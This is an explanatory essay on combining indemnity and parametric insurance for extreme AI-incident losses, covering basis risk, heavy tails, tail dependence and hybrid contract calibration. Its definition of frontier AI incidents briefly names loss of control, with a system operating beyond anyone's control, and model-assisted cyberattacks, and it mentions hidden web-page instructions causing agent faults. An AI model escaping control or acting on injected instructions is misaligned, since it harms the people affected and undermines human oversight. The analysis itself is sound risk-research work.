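# Combining Indemnity and Parametric Insurance for AI Incidents: Can Index Triggers Pay Quickly for Extreme Losses?

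## How indemnity, parametric and hybrid insurance work

Indemnity insurance pays the policyholder's actual loss once someone has verified it. Parametric insurance, also called index insurance, pays an amount that depends on an index, which is a measured quantity such as wind speed or an earthquake's magnitude. The contract sets the payment for each index value in advance, and the insurer pays that amount whatever the actual loss. A hybrid contract pays indemnity for losses up to a threshold and an index-based amount for larger ones.

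Parametric insurance was developed for natural disasters. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports that insurers now also face risks from the failure and misuse of advanced AI systems, and that some are trying out policies that pay a preset sum when a specified AI failure occurs. Very large losses are a harder case, and it is unclear whether a policy could pay within days of a serious AI incident, before anyone can say what the damage was or who is liable.

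### Indemnity cover, and why it is slow

An indemnity claim goes through four steps. The policyholder notifies the insurer of a loss. The insurer's claims adjuster investigates what happened and whether the policy covers it. The adjuster then values the loss. Finally, the insurer pays, negotiates or refuses the claim. According to Wharton's *Parametric Insurance for Disasters* (2020), months can pass between notice and payment. The US Congressional Research Service puts the wait at months or years.

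Liability claims are especially slow because the loss falls first on someone other than the policyholder. If a factory burns down, the owner can show the adjuster the damage. If the factory's product injures people, they have to come forward, make a case against the manufacturer, and negotiate or sue, and nobody knows what the insurer owes until they have finished. According to the 2025 annual report of Travelers, a large US insurer, its business division pays on average 49.2% of the cost of commercial property claims in the first year and another 35.3% in the second. For general liability, the figures are 2.9% and 10.6%, and after four years the company has still paid less than half. Travelers also raised its estimate of the cost of general liability claims from 2019 by about a fifth, from $1.447 billion initially to $1.752 billion by the end of 2025.

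Those claims have familiar causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main difficulty with claims about AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act with little human oversight, is investigating them. Suppose a policy excludes faults that originate in the underlying model, which the policyholder bought from a developer. To apply that exclusion, the adjuster may have to rerun prompts on the model alone, check the data the policyholder used to adapt it, and review the instructions it was running under. The cause may also lie outside the policyholder's systems, for instance in a web page with hidden instructions that has since changed or disappeared. All of this depends on logs that the policyholder may never have kept. The argument is based on how AI agents work rather than on settled claims, but the adjuster's job seems hard to speed up.

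### Parametric cover and basis risk

A parametric contract requires no investigation or valuation of the loss. It specifies an amount, a trigger (the condition on the index that must hold before a payment is due) and an impartial third party to confirm the reading. *Parametric Disaster Insurance* (2023), published by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, gives the example of a policy that pays $100,000 if an earthquake of magnitude 5.0 or more occurs. The contract will often also name back-up agencies in case the earthquake disables the first agency's sensors. Many contracts replace the single sum with a payment that rises with the severity of the event.

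Parametric insurance can pay within weeks because nobody inspects the damage. Dominica received nearly $19.3 million within 14 days of Hurricane Maria in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is very fast for insurance.

Parametric insurance pays quickly but carries basis risk, the risk that the index payment differs from the actual loss, in either direction. A shop owner with the $100,000 earthquake policy would receive $100,000 after a magnitude 5.2 quake, whether it did $30,000 of damage or $250,000. In the second case, she would be $150,000 short. If the quake measured 4.9, she would receive nothing, even with $60,000 of cracked walls. The New Orleans school district's policy paid nothing after Hurricane Francine damaged school buildings in 2024, because the winds stayed below the policy's 100 mph trigger.

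A parametric payment does not depend on the size of the loss, so the shop owner gets no more money if the damage is worse and still has good reason to limit it. This reduces moral hazard, the tendency to take less care to prevent or limit a loss when someone else pays for it. The NAIC points out this advantage, but it holds only if the policyholder cannot influence the index, as is the case with earthquakes.

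### Layers, reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurers seldom carry very large risks alone. They buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and arrange their cover in layers. The American Academy of Actuaries, in *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022), gives the example of a hypothetical company that insures coastal homes. The company bears the first $100 million of losses from a catastrophe, which is called its retention. Reinsurers pay the next $700 million. A catastrophe bond pays 60% of losses between $800 million and $1 billion, and reinsurers pay the other 40%. The cover stops at $1 billion, so the company bears any losses above that. A $900 million hurricane therefore costs the company $100 million, and a $1.5 billion hurricane costs it $600 million. A capped indemnity contract, which pays the verified loss up to a fixed maximum, also leaves the policyholder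 to bear any loss above the cap.

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors outside the insurance industry, and several authors have proposed such bonds for AI. A company set up for the purpose sells the bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. If a defined disaster occurs during the term, the investors lose some or all of their principal and the money goes to the sponsor, the party seeking protection. The contract defines the disaster through a trigger, and sponsors generally choose among four kinds.

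| Trigger | What determines the payment | Basis risk for the sponsor | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own verified losses | Lowest | Adjusters verify the claims, usually the slowest route |
| Industry loss | The whole insurance industry's loss from the event | Higher, since the sponsor's losses may not follow the industry's | A named agency estimates the industry's loss |
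| Modelled loss | The loss that an agreed computer model calculates for the event | Higher than indemnity, since the model may be wrong | Modellers run the event's measurements through the model |
| Parametric | Physical measurements of the event | Highest | Reporting stations supply the measurements |

A bond with a parametric trigger can pay quickly, but it can also pay nothing after a damaging event. Jamaica had a bond with $150 million of cover that depended on a storm's air pressure. Hurricane Beryl did significant damage in 2024 but missed the pressure threshold, so Jamaica received nothing (Xuan You, *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, 2026). Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, and Jamaica had the full $150 million by December.

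Sponsors who can choose mostly avoid that risk. The trade publication Artemis reported in *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage* (2026) that almost 78% of the cover issued in 2026 up to August had an indemnity trigger, the highest share in the market's history. Many of these sponsors are insurers, who want the bond to match their other reinsurance. Parametric triggers are most common among governments, which have less access to models of their own losses and need cash straight after a disaster. So the case for an index has to be that verifying losses would take too long or that nobody would sell the indemnity cover, rather than that the catastrophe bond market is growing.

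### The hybrid contract

Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance*, start from the second of these problems, losses so large that insurers will not cover them in full. Up to a threshold s, the insurer verifies the loss and pays it. For a larger loss, a capped contract would pay s, but theirs pays an amount computed from an index W, which may be a whole set of measurements available soon after the event (a later section gives the formula). This amount replaces the entire claim, including the part below s, so the insurer can pay before anyone finishes valuing the damage.

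An AI developer might hold such a policy with a threshold of $100 million. If a faulty product costs it $8 million in refunds, an adjuster assesses the claim as usual. If an attack through the developer's systems disables thousands of businesses for a week and the index passes its trigger, the insurer pays the amount set by the contract's scale, say $240 million, without auditing the damage. In the first days after the attack, nobody knows whether the loss has passed $100 million, so the insurer has to infer that from the index too. An inaccurate index can therefore lead the insurer to apply the wrong half of the contract, as well as to pay the wrong amount.

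Other combinations rely less on the index. Lopez and Nkameni contrast their design with one by Zhang (2024), which uses the index for small claims to save administrative costs. Adjusting a small claim can cost more than the claim justifies, and Wharton gives this as a reason why parametric cover can reach losses too small for indemnity insurance. Index errors on small claims are also small. The NAIC mentions two more variants. In one, the index payment equals the deductible of an ordinary policy. In the other, an immediate index payment is followed by normal claims adjustment, so the total payment still matches the actual loss. Using the index for the largest losses means relying on it for the rarest and most expensive events, where there is the least experience to check it against.

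### Heavy-tailed losses

How difficult this is depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A loss Y is heavy-tailed, or Pareto-type, when the chance that it exceeds an amount t falls roughly as a power of t:

P(Y > t) ~ t^(−1/γ)

The tail index is γ (gamma), and a larger γ means a heavier tail. When an amount doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls to a quarter of its previous value if γ = 1/2, to a half if γ = 1, and to about 71% if γ = 2.

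An insurer can sort possible losses into bands that double in size: $1 billion to $2 billion, $2 billion to $4 billion, $4 billion to $8 billion, and so on. With γ = 1/2, each band adds half as much to the expected loss as the band below it, so the total is finite. With γ = 1, each band is half as likely as the one below but twice as expensive, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Above 1, the higher bands add more than the lower ones. In both cases the mean is infinite, and no premium is high enough to cover a promise to pay every loss in full. Pricing is already difficult above 1/2, where the variance is infinite and the average of past claims is a poor guide to the next one. Real losses are limited, at least by the size of the economy, but that limit is too high to be much help in setting a price. Lopez and Nkameni therefore require the payout to have a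 finite mean even when the loss does not.

Trout and colleagues expect AI losses to be heavy-tailed. According to figures they cite, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could produce claims on thousands of policies at once. This accumulation risk, as insurers call it, is a good reason to suspect a heavy tail, but it does not determine the value of γ.

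### Which incidents, and whose loss

From here on, "frontier AI incident" means a harmful event involving a general-purpose AI model at or near the state of the art. Such events include cyberattacks carried out with the model's help and failures of infrastructure, such as power, payments or cloud computing, caused by a fault in the model. They also include mass harm to users and loss of control, where a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

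These events differ enormously in size. Trout and colleagues follow the insurance industry in calling a loss catastrophic once it reaches roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. They think private insurers could bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions, with some strain. They class scenarios above $50 billion as societal-scale and expect governments to provide most of the cover for them. A hybrid contract from private insurers is therefore a candidate for losses between the catastrophic and societal-scale thresholds. It could not cover the worst cases that people fear from AI, and no insurance could pay for human extinction.

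It also matters whose loss the contract covers. A developer can suffer a first-party loss, which is damage to its own systems, revenue or reputation, or it can be liable to others whom its product has harmed. Jia and colleagues similarly distinguish the operational risk of firms that use generative AI from the product risk of firms that supply it. An index payment goes to the policyholder, so it reaches the party that needs it when the developer's own service is down. But if the victims are hospitals and their patients, a quick payment to the developer does not compensate them until a settlement, a judgment or a contract term passes the money on. Parametric cover can therefore give a developer cash without resolving its liability. The NAIC also notes that some jurisdictions in India and South Africa require proof of loss, which can slow the payment down.

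### What the contract needs in order to work

Public agencies supply much of what a parametric contract needs for hurricanes and earthquakes, but it is unclear whether any of the following conditions can be met for AI incidents.

1. The index has to be available within days. An index that waits for the investigation saves no time.
2. Someone independent has to measure it. Moss, an interviewee of Insurance Journal (2017), named the US weather agency NOAA for hurricanes and the US Geological Survey for earthquakes, and argued that independence removes both subjectivity and worries about moral hazard.
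3. It has to be hard to manipulate. A storm has no interest in the payout, but a developer that counts its own incidents does, and an attacker might.
4. It has to be extreme when the loss is extreme. Statisticians call this tail dependence: the chance that the index is extreme given that the loss is, in the limit of ever rarer events. An index can track everyday losses well and still fail here. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) treats the property as essential for large claims, and finding an index that has it as a challenging task that takes a lot of data.
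5. Someone has to be able to estimate the tail of the losses. The difference between γ = 0.8 and γ = 1.2 is the difference between a finite and an infinite expected loss.
6. There have to be enough verified losses to calibrate on, each with its index value alongside. Lopez and Nkameni observe that readings of the index alone are cheap to collect, while such pairs can be scarce, especially for emerging risks.

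## What theory says about index payments for extreme losses

Parametric insurance reduces moral hazard, but it can leave the policyholder with a large shortfall, Y − X, where Y is the loss and X is the payment.

Doherty and Richter (2002), in *Moral Hazard, Basis Risk, and Gap Insurance*, studied a buyer who faces this trade-off, such as an insurer looking for reinsurance. The buyer can hedge its losses with a parametric contract, called an index hedge, and add gap insurance. *The Effectiveness of Gap Insurance With Respect to Basis Risk* (Gatzert and Kellner, 2013) describes gap insurance as covering the difference between an insurer's actual loss and the payout from the index contract.

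Suppose a storm costs an insurer $900 million and its index hedge pays $700 million. A gap policy that covers half the difference pays another $100 million, and the insurer bears the remaining $100 million. The insurer also pays 50 cents of each extra dollar of loss caused by careless claims handling. An ordinary policy covering half of all losses would give it the same incentive to be careful, but would leave it with $450 million of the loss. The combination can therefore offer more protection for the same moral hazard.

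Doherty and Richter found that the gain depends heavily on the transaction costs of the two contracts. If the index hedge has no transaction costs, the buyer always buys some of the hedge, provided that the index and the loss are positively correlated, and always adds some gap insurance. But real index contracts have transaction costs, and gap insurance again requires a claims adjuster to verify the loss. For an AI incident whose damage nobody can measure well, the parties may have wanted to avoid that verification.

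### Why a cautious buyer may refuse index cover

Without gap insurance, an index policy can leave its buyer worse off than having no insurance, because the buyer may pay the premium, suffer the loss and receive nothing. Clarke (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, showed that this possibility changes who should want the product.

Suppose a firm worth $150 million has a one in ten chance of losing $100 million in the coming year. An insurer charges $15 million for a policy that pays $100 million if an index reaches a set trigger. The trigger also has a one in ten chance of being met, so the expected payout is $10 million, but the trigger is not met for one in three of the firm's losses.

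| What happens | Probability | Firm's wealth without cover | Firm's wealth with cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, and the index pays | 6.7% | $50 million | $135 million |
| Loss, and the index does not pay | 3.3% | $50 million | $35 million |
| No loss, but the index pays | 3.3% | $150 million | $235 million |
| No loss and no payment | 86.7% | $150 million | $135 million |

The policy lowers the firm's worst outcome from $50 million to $35 million. A firm that cared only about its worst outcome would therefore buy none at any price above zero. A firm indifferent to risk would also refuse, because the policy costs more than it pays on average, so demand comes from firms in between. In the working-paper version, Clarke (2011) gives a formula for buyers with constant absolute risk aversion, whose attitude to a given gamble does not depend on their wealth. Under this formula, a mildly risk-averse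 firm in this example (a coefficient of 1 per $100 million) would buy 24% of the cover on offer. A firm three times as risk-averse would buy 54%, but one ten times as risk-averse would buy 24%, and one twenty times as risk-averse would buy 12%. With reliable indemnity insurance, demand would keep rising with risk aversion.

Clarke proposes that poor farmers were right to buy little weather insurance, whereas economists had blamed mistrust, poor understanding or lack of cash. In trials in two Indian states, only 5 to 10% of households in the study areas bought cover, although they overwhelmingly named rainfall as their most important risk, and the most risk-averse seemed to buy least. Using 261 pairs of maize yields and index payouts from an unnamed developing country, the working paper finds that no risk-averse farmer should buy the product at more than 1.75 times its expected payout. Every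 unsubsidised Indian policy for which researchers had calculated this multiple cost at least 1.75 times its expected payout.

The figure of 1.75 does not apply to rare catastrophes. Under Clarke's general condition, some risk-averse buyers will want an index policy as long as the premium is below the average payment when a loss occurs. If the loss has a one in a hundred chance and the index again misses a third of losses, the premium can reach about 66 times the expected payout before every risk-averse buyer should refuse. The policy still makes the worst outcome worse, because a buyer who pays the premium can suffer the loss and receive nothing. This matters most to the buyers with the most reason to fear that outcome.

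The problem is also fairly cheap to fix. Clarke points out that a gap policy that only refunds the premium after a loss that the index misses would be enough to move the most cautious buyer from no cover to full cover. A hybrid contract does something similar, since a policyholder whose index fails to trigger can still claim under the indemnity part. The remaining danger is that the index triggers but pays far too little.

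### Getting the trigger right

Lopez and Thomas, in *Parametric insurance for extreme risks*, separate the question of whether the index pays when it should from the question of how much it pays. Suppose the policyholder wants cover for losses of at least y₀, and the insurer pays when the index W reaches w₀. Two probabilities then describe how well the trigger works:

π₊ = P(W ≥ w₀ | Y ≥ y₀)

π₋ = P(W < w₀ | Y < y₀)

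The policyholder wants π₊ close to 1 so that large losses lead to payment, while the insurer wants π₋ close to 1 so that small losses do not. Lowering w₀ raises π₊ but also lowers π₋.

When large losses are rare, even a high π₋ can be too low. For example, if ten of 1,000 policy-years bring a large loss, with π₊ = 0.90 and π₋ = 0.95, the insurer pays for nine of the ten large losses but also pays in about 50 of the other 990 years. More than four fifths of the payments go to policyholders who had no large loss, and the premium has to cover those payments too.

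Correlation between an index and losses mostly reflects ordinary events in the middle of the distribution, so Lopez and Thomas use tail dependence instead. They set the loss and index thresholds so that each has the same probability u of being exceeded. Tail dependence is the limit of π₊ as u approaches zero. If it is zero, the index eventually becomes useless as a signal of losses as they get rarer.

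Copulas show how much this can matter. A copula is a formula for how the ranks of two quantities go together, regardless of their sizes. Lopez and Thomas use three copulas, Frank, Gumbel and survival Clayton, and give them the same Kendall's tau. Tau is the chance that, of two events, the one with the higher index value also has the larger loss, minus the chance that it has the smaller loss. A tau of 0.5 means that the index ranks three pairs out of four correctly. At that value, the standard formulas give the following chances that the index is extreme when the loss is.

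| Copula (Kendall's tau = 0.5) | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 37% | 5% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Gumbel | 62% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Survival Clayton | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

All three indices rank events equally well overall, but for a one-in-a-thousand loss, the Frank index would miss 99 times out of 100, while the survival Clayton index would miss fewer than one time in three. An insurer would struggle to use past claims to tell the indices apart, because even forty claims would include only four in the top tenth.

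### When the loss has a heavier tail than the payment

An index that triggers reliably can still pay the wrong amount. Lopez and Thomas measure this error by the average shortfall and the average squared error, given that the loss exceeds some large amount t. The average shortfall shows whether the policy tends to underpay. The squared error also captures errors that cancel out in that average because the policy overpays some claims and underpays others.

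Their benchmark is a world in which Y and X both follow the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. That is a reasonable description of a total made up of many small independent claims. As t grows, the average shortfall approaches

E[Y − X | Y ≥ t] ≈ (μ_Y − μ_X) + (1 − ρσ_X/σ_Y)(t − μ_Y)

where μ stands for a mean, σ for a standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between loss and payment. If the means and standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the policyholder short by 50 cents for every dollar by which t exceeds the mean. A correlation of 0.9 reduces that to 10 cents. Correlation is a good enough guide here, and large deviations are rare anyway. A normally distributed loss lands five standard deviations above its mean about once in 3.5 million draws.

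Heavy tails change this. Lopez and Thomas assume that Y and X are both Pareto-type and that the loss has the higher tail index, γ_Y > γ_X. They prove that the average shortfall then grows at least in proportion to t, and the average squared error in proportion to t². The Gaussian errors grow at those rates too, but a better index can shrink them towards nothing. In the heavy-tailed case there is a minimum rate of growth, and it does not depend on how closely the index and the loss move together. (The first result needs both tail indices to be below 1, so that the means exist. The second needs them below 1/2, so that the variances do.)

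The proof rests on a simple observation. Take a number h slightly above 1. The shortfall is at least t whenever the loss exceeds ht and the payment stays below (h − 1)t, so

P(Y − X ≥ t) ≥ P(Y ≥ ht) − P(X ≥ (h − 1)t)

Both terms on the right shrink as t grows, but the second shrinks faster because the payment has the lighter tail. Eventually the second term is negligible, leaving the chance of a loss slightly larger than t. Very large shortfalls are therefore almost as common as very large losses. This result does not depend on how X and Y are related. Whatever index is used, payments of the necessary size are too rare to cover all the losses that need them.

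For example, suppose the index is the best possible one and ranks events perfectly by loss, so the largest loss always receives the largest payment. Losses and payments both start at $10 million, and the loss has a tail index of 0.7.

| Chance of a loss at least this large | Loss | Payment if γ_X = 0.65 | Payment if γ_X = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $251 million | $200 million (79%) | $100 million (40%) |
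| 1 in 10,000 | $6.3 billion | $4.0 billion (63%) | $1.0 billion (16%) |
| 1 in 1 million | $158 billion | $79 billion (50%) | $10 billion (6%) |

The share covered falls towards zero in both columns, at a speed that depends on how far apart the tails are. The theorem describes the limit, and a contract can still work quite well for losses short of it. With γ_X = 0.65, for example, the policyholder still recovers most of a one in 10,000 loss. But the insurer has to know the tail of the losses that accurately, and Lopez and Thomas warn that even a slight error in the tail index can open a large gap.

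Lopez and Thomas regard an exact match between the tails of the payment and the loss as purely theoretical, since it would take a coincidence, and a payment with a heavier tail than the loss would tend to overcompensate. A more basic obstacle to matching the tails is that if the loss has an infinite mean, so would the payment.

A capped indemnity contract has the same problem, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer indemnity to an index. Any contract with a maximum payout has a lighter tail than a Pareto-type loss, and Lopez and Thomas note that their results extend to light-tailed payments. Index cover adds the chance of a wrong payment below the maximum. For a hybrid contract, the important question is whether its index payments, errors included, serve the policyholder better than a flat payment of s.

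The proof does count against selling full gap insurance on top of an index payment. It shows that Y − X has the same tail index as Y, so the gap insurer would take on the same heavy tail that made the original loss so hard to insure. Doherty and Richter's combination is much more promising when losses have moderate tails or the gap policy has a limit.

### A simulation and a test on floods

Lopez and Thomas also simulated what happens before the limit. They modelled a parametric policy for data breaches, in which the index is the number of records stolen and the payment is the cost that a formula estimates from that number. The actual loss follows a similar formula with a somewhat different record count and different coefficients, so it is related to the payment but not equal to it. They linked the two record counts through each of the three copulas, with Kendall's tau at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

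In every case, the average shortfall rose roughly linearly with the loss, and the squared error rose roughly with the square of the loss. The slope for the shortfall clearly depended on the copula. With the Frank copula it was close to 1, so the shortfall was about as large as the loss and the policy was nearly worthless for the largest breaches. The slope was lower with the Gumbel and survival Clayton copulas. Tail dependence therefore helps over the range of losses simulated, even though it cannot change the limit as losses grow.

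These results were then compared with three easier cases. In two of them, the loss equals the payment plus a random error or the payment times a random error, so the loss and the payment have the same tail index, and the policy did much better. In the third, the Gaussian case, the policy did worse in some situations because there is no tail dependence, although this case should have been the easiest.

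The squared-error results need some caution because the payments in the main simulation have a tail index of about 0.71, and the true average squared error is infinite when the index is above 0.5. A simulation always produces a finite average, but that average depends on the few largest draws and may not converge as the sample grows.

The test on real data used 1,133 floods in 142 countries between 1950 and 2020. The loss was the economic damage, and the index was based on the number of people affected and the country. Lopez and Thomas estimated the tail by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for amounts above a high threshold, to the most damaging fifth of the floods. The estimated tail index was 0.71, so the mean is finite but the variance is not. About 227 floods lie above the threshold, which gives a standard error of about 0.11 by the usual approximation. The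 plausible range is therefore roughly 0.5 to 0.9, even with seventy years of floods from around the world.

To set the payment, they used a regression tree, which sorts past events into groups and predicts a new event's damage as the average for its group. They divided the floods into ten parts, trained the tree on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test. They also sorted the floods into ten classes by actual damage and calculated the typical error in each. Damage was hardest to predict for the most severe floods.

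That result is consistent with the theory but is not a strong test of it. Errors in dollars would tend to rise with the size of the damage under almost any method, and a tree that predicts group averages can never predict more than the largest of those averages, which caps its payments. The estimated tail index is also too high for the squared-error theorem to apply. Still, the floods show that a sensible index and a standard method, trained on over a thousand events, can do badly on the events that matter most.

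### When pooling stops helping

Insurers normally share large risks. Suppose ten insurers each face an independent loss and agree to split all ten equally. Each is now exposed to ten possible losses instead of one, but a loss has to be ten times as large to do the same harm. With a Pareto tail, a loss ten times as large is 10^(1/γ) times as rare. Sharing therefore multiplies each insurer's chance of a very large loss by about 10^(1 − 1/γ). The chance falls to a tenth if γ = 1/2, hardly changes if γ = 1, and more than triples if γ = 2.

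Mathematicians had long known that this happens far out in the tail. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proved that for Pareto losses with infinite means it happens at every loss size. Take γ = 2 and a minimum loss of $1 million. An insurer that keeps its own loss has a 10% chance of paying more than $100 million. If two such insurers share their losses equally, each has a 14% chance. Sharing raises the chance of exceeding any amount above the minimum, so anyone who prefers smaller losses, and can compare the two positions at all, should prefer not to share. With finite means, this cannot happen at every loss size, except in the trivial case where all the losses are identical.

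The qualification about comparing the two positions is needed because a risk-averse buyer in the usual expected-utility model assigns both an expected utility of minus infinity and so cannot rank them. But the result does apply to Value-at-Risk, a measure regulators use for banks and insurers, defined as the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a given small probability. By that measure, a shared portfolio needs more capital than the separate ones together. According to *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025), later work has extended the result to independent Pareto losses that differ from one another.

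Assuming that losses are independent is optimistic for AI, because one faulty model could affect many policyholders. If a single fault caused the same loss at all ten insurers, pooling would leave each insurer's loss unchanged, since each would pay a tenth of ten identical losses. Accumulation risk can therefore remove the benefit of pooling even when the mean loss is finite.

Infinite-mean estimates are common for catastrophe losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects many of them. Converted to the tail index γ, they are about 0.7 to 1.7 for earthquake losses, 1.4 to 1.7 for nuclear accidents, and about 1.2 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. The tail index for AI losses has to be estimated separately, from incident and claims data.

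The natural objection to infinite-mean models is that real losses are limited, and an insurer's losses are limited further by its policy limits or its capital. Any loss with an upper bound has a finite mean, so enough pooling must eventually help. Chen and Wang accept that the financial world is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better, and because corrections such as imposing a bound can give varying or misleading results.

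The problem with a bound is that the average loss then depends on the bound chosen. Under the same tail as before, with γ = 2 and a minimum loss of $1 million, a bound of $1 billion gives an average loss of $62 million, while a bound of $100 billion gives $631 million, about ten times as much.

Insurers may also fail to share risk when losses are bounded. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) modelled insurers with limited liability and heavy-tailed risks. They found that insurers may decline to offer catastrophe cover or take part in reinsurance even when the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully. Chen and Wang explain that the value of diversification in this model is U-shaped, so sharing a little risk is worse than sharing none, but sharing a lot is better.

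As a simplified example, suppose each insurer can absorb $100 million and no single loss can exceed $10 billion. If ten insurers share losses equally, one loss of more than $1 billion ruins all ten, including nine that would have survived without the pool. With a hundred insurers, no single loss can ruin the pool, but no insurer wants to be among the first ten to join. Ibragimov and colleagues conclude that a central agency may have to coordinate their entry, which is a reason for governments to be involved even where private capital is sufficient.

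The reply about finite losses is thus strongest for the insurer. A hybrid contract with a maximum index payment caps the insurer's risk at an amount stated in the contract. The insurer can calculate a finite expected payout and, with enough partners, share the risk. But the maximum does not reduce Y. Any part of Y above the maximum stays with the policyholder or, if the policyholder goes bankrupt, with the people it has harmed.

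If the loss Y has an infinite mean, the average shortfall Y − X is infinite under every contract that an insurer could afford to sell, so it cannot be used to compare contracts. Lopez and Nkameni instead use the ratio X/Y, the share of the loss that the contract pays. This ratio normally lies between 0 and 1 and is easy for a policyholder to understand. But it is 60% both for a $600 million payment on a $1 billion loss and for a $60 billion payment on a $100 billion loss, although the first policyholder is $400 million short and the second is $40 billion short.

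## Calibrating a hybrid contract: simulations and tornado losses

In Lopez and Nkameni's hybrid contract, the insurer uses the index readings W to decide whether a loss Y counts as larger than the threshold s and, if it does, how much to pay. The payment X is

X = Y if T(W) ≤ s

X = s × φ(W) if T(W) > s

T(W) is an estimate of the loss from the index readings, used only to decide which line applies. φ(W) is the index payment as a multiple of the threshold s, so if s = $100 million and φ(W) = 2.5, the insurer pays $250 million. Lopez and Nkameni keep φ(W) at 1 or more in both their applications, so the index payment is never below s.

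The estimate T(W) can be too high or too low, which gives four cases. For s = $100 million, the table compares these cases with an indemnity contract capped at $100 million.

| Loss | Trigger | Hybrid contract pays | Share of loss | Capped contract pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | Correctly not met | $60 million, after verification | 100% | $60 million |
| $400 million | Correctly met | $250 million, soon after the event | 63% | $100 million |
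| $400 million | Missed | $400 million, after verification | 100% | $100 million |
| $20 million | Falsely met | At least $100 million, soon after the event | At least 500% | $20 million |

When the trigger correctly fires on a $400 million loss, the policyholder is still $150 million short, but it receives more than twice what the capped contract would pay and does not have to wait for an adjuster. If the trigger misses the same loss, the insurer owes the full $400 million, so a policyholder that can wait would prefer a miss. Under an ordinary parametric policy, a miss leaves the policyholder with nothing.

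The false trigger costs the insurer at least $80 million more than the loss. Lopez (2025), in *Parametric insurance under demand and solvency constraints*, notes that French law might also treat an overpayment as unjustified enrichment, although a genuine claim may protect the policyholder.

### What the calibration maximises

The insurer has to choose φ from past data. Minimising the average squared error would not work, because when the tail index is above 1/2, that average is infinite for any φ that caps payments.

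Lopez and Nkameni therefore work with the share X/Y. They choose φ to maximise

E[L(X/Y − f(π))]

where π is the premium, which equals the expected payout plus a loading. The function f turns a higher premium into a larger penalty. Without it, the best contract would simply be the most generous one. L is an increasing function. With L(x) = x, the formula gives the average share paid, less the penalty for price. In their applications Lopez and Nkameni use L(x) = −exp(−1.5x), which gives less credit for each further increase in the share. A contract that always pays half the loss then scores better than one that pays everything half the time and nothing otherwise. They accept that the choice of L rests on assumptions about policyholders, and that insurers would need data on their customers to test it.

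The share is a convenient measure, but it has drawbacks for catastrophe cover. An extra dollar paid on a $200 million loss raises the share twice as much as an extra dollar paid on a $400 million loss. An insurer maximising the average share with a fixed expected payout would therefore pay the smaller losses in full and nothing on the largest. The minimum payment of s rules out that extreme, but the measure still gives more weight to the smaller of the large losses.

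The other drawback is that overpayments count as gains. A $100 million payment on a $20 million loss is a share of 500%, which in a plain average makes up for four claims that receive nothing. The exponential form of L greatly reduces this effect during calibration, but the comparison with the capped contract uses the plain average, so the effect returns there.

*Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025) uses a different criterion, which weights underpayment and overpayment separately. The best fixed payment is then an expectile of the loss, a kind of average that rises as underpayment gets more weight relative to overpayment. Suppose the loss after a trigger is equally likely to be $100 million or $400 million. With equal weights the best payment is $250 million, and with three times the weight on underpayment it is $325 million. This criterion accounts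 for the size of the error, but an expectile exists only when the mean loss is finite, so it cannot replace the share for the heaviest tails.

### Using few verified losses and many index readings

Estimating the criterion directly takes many past events for which the insurer knows both the loss and the index readings. Lopez and Nkameni prove that for a large threshold it is enough to know two things about the loss at each reading w. One is S(s|w), the chance that the loss exceeds s. The other is the tail index γ(w). Above a high threshold, the Pareto form supplies the rest of the distribution. The criterion is then approximately

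L(1 − f(π)) × E[1 − S(s|W) × Φ₀(φ(W), γ(W))]

where Φ₀ measures what is lost when the contract pays φ(W) times the threshold instead of the actual loss. The simplest case, L(x) = x, shows how this works. Before the penalty for price, the average share paid at reading w is

1 − S(s|w) × (1 − φ(w)/(1 + γ(w)))

If γ(w) = 0.5 and the insurer pays exactly s for every loss above s, the policyholder recovers two thirds of such a loss on average. With γ(w) = 1, it recovers half. (In the general theorem, the printed definition of Φ₀ lacks a factor of φ(w)^(−1/γ(w)) on its integral term, which the proof includes. The simple formula here takes it into account.)

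This leads to a calibration in two steps.

1. The insurer takes the n past events that have both a verified loss and index readings, and estimates S(s|w) and γ(w) from them. Logistic regression can supply the first, and regression trees designed for extreme values can supply both.
2. It then averages the approximate criterion over a larger set of m index readings, most of which have no verified loss attached, and picks the φ with the highest average.

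Suppose an insurer has readings for 5,000 outages but verified losses for only 300. The 300 losses show how damage depends on the readings, and the 5,000 readings show how often each combination occurs. Using easily collected readings this way is sensible, but Lopez and Nkameni show that it reduces only part of the error in the chosen contract. That part shrinks with the square root of m. The rest comes from the estimates of S and γ, and in general it shrinks only as n grows. The premium used in the second step also comes from the n verified losses.

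About 45 of the 300 losses would lie above a threshold at the 85th percentile. The usual approximation gives a standard error of roughly 0.3 for a tail index near 1, so the insurer could not tell an index of 0.8 from one of 1.2. The average share of a loss that the policyholder recovers is not very sensitive to this difference. If the insurer pays s for each loss above s, the policyholder recovers 56% of such a loss on average at 0.8 and 45% at 1.2. The price of full cover is extremely sensitive to it, because the mean loss is finite at 0.8 but infinite at 1.2.

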